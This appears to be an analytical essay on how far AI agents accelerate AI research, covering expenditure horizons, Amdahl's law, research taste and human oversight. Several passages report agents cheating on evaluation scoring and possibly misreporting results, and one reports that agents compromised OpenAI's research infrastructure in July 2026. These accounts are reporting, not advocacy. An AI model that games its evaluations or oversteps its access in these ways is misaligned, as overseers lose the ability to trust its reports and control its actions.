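Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 20 of them low. A robot can pick only the low apples, for $1 each, while a person can pick any apple for $10. With $20, the robot picks all 20 low apples, and a person would pick two. Spending more on the robot, or adding a second one, yields no more apples. A person matches the robot's 20 apples at $200, which is the robot's expenditure horizon, and picks more than the robot at any larger budget. The best plan is to spend $20 on the robot and the rest on people. With $200, this plan picks 20 + 18 = 38 apples, compared with 20 from either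 alone.

In this model, earlier work by agents leaves less for the next agent to find, but earlier work by people doesn't change how agents compare with people. The NanoGPT record that METR started from already contained some improvements written by AI, so the horizons may be lower than they would have been if people had written all the code.

The model also implies that a new agent brings a burst of progress, which then fades until a more capable one arrives. How much this speeds up AI research depends on how many more improvements each new agent can find. METR's curves broadly fit this pattern, with early gains that flattened out, although the newer models kept improving slowly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. If agents' returns stopped shrinking faster than people's, the two curves would no longer cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. If that happened across the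 whole field and not just in one contest, many definitions would count it as automated AI research.

METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the NanoGPT contest. The study didn't measure what people can achieve with agents' help. The horizon seems to vary greatly between problems. On the weak-to-strong problem, agents were still far ahead of the two human researchers at a budget of about $17,000. One likely reason is that those researchers spent a week on four existing methods, whereas the leading NanoGPT contestants had worked on the same program for months.

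### Who decides what counts as evidence?

| Project | Who chose the problem | What decided success | Result | Did it hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Researchers | Share of a gap recovered | 97%, compared with 23% for people | Mostly in maths, partly in coding, no clear gain in production |
| Ten safety problems | Researchers | Benchmarks | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | Yes, on a hidden benchmark and larger models |
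| NanoGPT | Contest organisers | Training time | 1–1.5% faster | Maintainer doubted that much of it would |
| Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors | The authors' judgement | Both rejected | Not tested |
| Four earlier attempts | Researchers, from ideas by agents | Checks by agents and people, then peer review | One paper accepted | Not tested |

A fixed score defines what counts as evidence for an agent. The agent keeps a method that raises the score, and otherwise can try another within the hour. The persona agent had no fixed score. It had to decide which traits, data and comparisons would convince an expert, and the expert criticised those decisions. TasteVal is consistent with this, since compute multipliers roughly halved when models could no longer see the scoring rule.

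But some projects also set a higher standard than others. Anthropic's teams compared agents with a week of tuning and with ideas that nobody had been able to test. Kirgis and colleagues compared them with papers that had taken months. Agents might compare reasonably well with two researchers who spent a week on the persona question, but much worse with a specialist who had worked on the weak-to-strong problem for a year. A fairer test would give people and agents the same question and budget, once with a score and once without.

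A fixed score doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because somebody has to build it and notice when it stops measuring what it should. Wen and colleagues tried hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, but the agents still found ways to do it. Wen and colleagues now expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Whether the rejected papers are strong evidence against faster AI progress depends on how laboratories spend their time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If most of it resembles the NanoGPT contest, agents could contribute a lot even if they never write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

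## Which decisions still rest with people, and do they set the pace?

Agents that can run a whole research project still usually get their question from someone else. In 2026 METR assessed the risks of agents inside four leading AI developers. According to *rTaste*, METR saw no sign that any of the four depended on agents to choose its research agenda or decide its budgets. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

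Anthropic compares the division of work between people and Claude to a career at the company. New employees get a specific task, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude can now find a method for reaching an engineering goal, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose in both engineering and research.

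This doesn't seem to have changed much by November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR says it was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, but that it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

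thezvi also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a short series of data. Claude can also "lead" a task that a person has chosen, so the first part of the forecast could come true while people still set the whole agenda.

Agents can still influence an agenda they have no power to set. If Claude writes ten proposals and a research manager picks one, the manager has made the decision, but only among options Claude thought of. An assessment of who approves agendas and budgets could easily miss this influence.

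### More code than people can review

Anthropic's engineers can now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. If checking a day's code took an hour in 2024, checking eight times as much would take a full working day. Anthropic now uses a Claude reviewer to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The company tested this tool on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

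This result is useful because people had missed all of those bugs. But the test covers only bugs that got past human reviewers, so it doesn't show that the tool could replace them. The tool might miss many of the bugs that people catch. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raised, and each one takes somebody's time.

The company's staff, working with Claude, also now produce far more ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations than it can pursue. A laboratory in this position gains much more from a model that can reliably reject bad ideas than from one that proposes more ideas. In tests of research taste, models have performed worst at rejecting bad ideas.

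Neither problem has stopped Anthropic from speeding up. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. That list does not include human review or direction. METR also had little confidence in its assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### If progress is mostly incremental

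Anthropic argues that human judgement won't slow AI progress much because most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, not from rare ideas like the Transformer. The speed of this work depends mostly on how quickly a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Anthropic puts setting the direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more research, even if Claude never acquired research taste.

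The objection is that choosing the problem matters most, and incremental work involves many such choices. Somebody has to decide what to scale up, which failure to fix first, and whether a fix is good enough to keep.

Running more experiments can also make a wrong choice waste more compute. Suppose a team runs ten experiments a month and takes three months to abandon a bad approach, and agents then let it run a hundred a month. If the team needs 30 results to see that the approach is bad, it now finds out in nine days and wastes no more compute than before. But if the problem shows up only in a large training run three months later, the team will have wasted 300 experiments instead of 30. Faster execution therefore makes judgement less important when results come back quickly and more important when they come back slowly.

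Quick results help only if someone interprets them correctly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran hundreds of experiments but dropped promising approaches because their tests were too small.

The pace also depends on whether incremental work can continue without new ideas. Suppose a major idea comes every four years and opens up four years of smaller improvements. If AI completes those improvements in one year, progress will be very fast for a year and then almost stop until the next major idea. Over the four years, the laboratory makes the same improvements, only sooner. If there are always more improvements to find, the faster pace can last. METR reported seeing no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which favours the second possibility so far, but the acceleration had lasted only about a year.

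Anthropic also thinks taste may be an ordinary capability that models acquire late. Models once could not explain jokes, work out what people believe or solve linguistic riddles, and then became good at all three.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The internet contains many explained jokes, and almost anyone can tell at once whether an explanation is right. But few records show which research directions a laboratory considered and rejected, and the value of a direction may not be clear for years. TasteVal's trend is better evidence because it shows models getting better at choosing experiments, although they did not choose the problems themselves. Anthropic itself acknowledges that more data and compute might not give models a great researcher's judgement, in which case that would take a new idea.

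### Directing twenty times as much work

If setting the direction is 5% of the work and AI makes the rest almost instant, Amdahl's law allows a 20-fold speedup. But AI isn't yet that fast. One Anthropic employee estimated that models implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times faster than before. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of work that AI doesn't accelerate.

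| Share of work not sped up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 9% | 5.5x | 10x | 11x |
| 44% | 2.0x | 2.2x | 2.3x |

If agents work ten times faster than people, whether direction-setting takes 1% or 9% of the work makes fairly little difference to overall speed. If they work a hundred times faster, it makes a fivefold difference. Human direction would therefore seriously limit the pace only once execution was much faster than the employee described.

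If setting direction were the only part of the work that AI hadn't sped up, Anthropic's research should already be moving five to nine times faster. METR measured about twice the old rate of progress. Under Amdahl's law, a gain of 2 would mean that about 44% of the work was as slow as before, far more than anyone attributes to setting direction. The comparison is rough, because METR measured improvement in models rather than the speed of research, and research may be getting harder. But it suggests that most of the shortfall has other causes, such as waiting for chips, checking code, or running experiments that add little.

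A 20-fold gain would also change how researchers spend their time. Someone who now spends 2 hours of a 40-hour week setting the direction of one project would spend all 40 hours setting the direction of 20. The number of good projects would rise 20-fold only if that person chose as well as before. If the share of good choices fell from half to a fifth, the average number of good projects would rise from 0.5 to 4. That is an eightfold gain from 20 times the work, and the other 16 projects would use compute for little or no benefit.

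Even someone who always ranked projects correctly would start with the most valuable one and then move on to less valuable ones. If each project were worth 10% less than the one before, 20 projects would together be worth about 8.8 times as much as the first. Anthropic has a surplus of ideas, so it won't run out of projects, but presumably not all of them are as valuable as the ones it was already pursuing.

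Most researchers direct far less work than this. In August, OpenAI's agents put in about three workdays for each human workday, and its researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once. Fortune (2026) reports that only a few seem comfortable managing many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. This may reflect inexperience with new tools more than a lasting limit.

### Lossy self-improvement

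In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate routine research on models. But he expects every stage of the process to lose some of the gain, and the losses to grow as laboratories add agents and compute. He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

One source of loss is that agents work best on a single number, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, and a better score doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stages in which a laboratory shapes a model's behaviour, is in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that people were excited during his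 doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, but it never changed how he worked.

A laboratory also can't easily use thousands of agents on one problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions and people have to supervise the agents. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but that few people would gain more from 30 or 40. He also doubts that many people could come up with 300 to 400 tasks for agents every day. Over an eight-hour day, 300 tasks is one every 96 seconds.

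The longer each task keeps an agent busy, the fewer tasks a person has to think of. Thirty agents would need 300 tasks a day if each finished ten, but only 30 if each task took a whole day. An agent could also divide a large task among others. This limit should therefore loosen as agents handle longer tasks. For now, agents often need help with long tasks. More than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

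Tests of agents give mixed support to Lambert's point about repetition. Models converged on the same ideas in *rTaste*, and so did agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project when researchers didn't give them different starting directions. But in the company's later project on ten safety problems, agents did about as well when they chose their own directions as when researchers assigned them.

Lambert's third source of loss is competition for resources inside the company. Small optimisations use less than $1 million a day, but he doubts that leaders would ever give agents full control of research compute worth billions. METR's finding on budgets fits this view. Lambert calls this competition a minor source of friction, but thinks that better models will never remove it.

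Lambert's forecast of a straight line is hard to test without knowing the scale. Gaining 15 ECI points a year is a straight line on the index, but it corresponds to exponential growth in training compute, at ten times a year. Anthropic's own index has bent upwards since October 2025, which is some evidence against steady progress. However, Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and doubted only that the acceleration would continue.

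Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), made the stronger claim that AI's help with research would not produce an obvious acceleration. METR's measurements contradict this for at least one company. The essay responded to *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI research would speed up enormously within a few years. Lambert objected that real research depends on examining data, building intuition and sometimes following a hunch, none of which resembles raising a score.

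A reader who thinks rapid self-improvement is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. It assumes that automating all coding with AI would speed up research only about fivefold, and that people working without AI would then need about five more years to build AI that can do all of the research, including the messy parts. At five times the speed, that work would take one year. The reader expected a speed-up closer to threefold, at which the same work would take 20 months. If the remaining work would take people 15 years without AI, it would take five years at three times the speed. Both sides agree that research judgement is hard to automate, but they disagree about how much work that will take.

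### Reasons to keep a decision

A laboratory may leave a decision to a person because the person has better judgement, because somebody has to check what the agents did, or because somebody has to be accountable for the outcome. Only the first reason disappears when models acquire research taste.

Laboratories could measure how far human judgement still justifies human control by recording what their agents would have chosen and comparing the results later. Anthropic has done something similar with single steps in research sessions, but not with whole projects or budgets. The data METR saw at Anthropic included records that attributed progress to specific staff members. If a few people accounted for most of the progress, that would be good evidence that taste is scarce and valuable, though the same people might also have had the most compute.

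People need to check an agent's work even if it has excellent taste, because it can still misreport a result or pursue the wrong objective. The agents in the weak-to-strong project were good at finding methods, but some cheated on the scoring. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. People can also lose track of work they delegate. One Anthropic employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

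If choosing and checking each make up 5% of the work, and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can become at most ten times faster. If models take over the choosing, the limit rises to 20 times, and any further gain has to come from faster checking. A laboratory can speed up checking by having people review only a sample of the work, or by giving more of it to AI reviewers, but it might then miss mistakes that a person would have caught. Anthropic expects that if AI did all of its development, people would spend most of their effort on oversight and verification.

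Accountability matters most for decisions that are rare and expensive, such as whether to start a large training run, release a model or stop work on one. A company's leaders have to answer for these decisions to investors, customers and governments, even if a model's advice is better than their own judgement. A single such decision can stop a large part of a laboratory's research, so these decisions matter more than their tiny share of working time would imply under Amdahl's law.

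In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI examined fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, whose compute rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The July shutdown slowed the company's training as a whole, while the August restriction mostly changed which models it trained.
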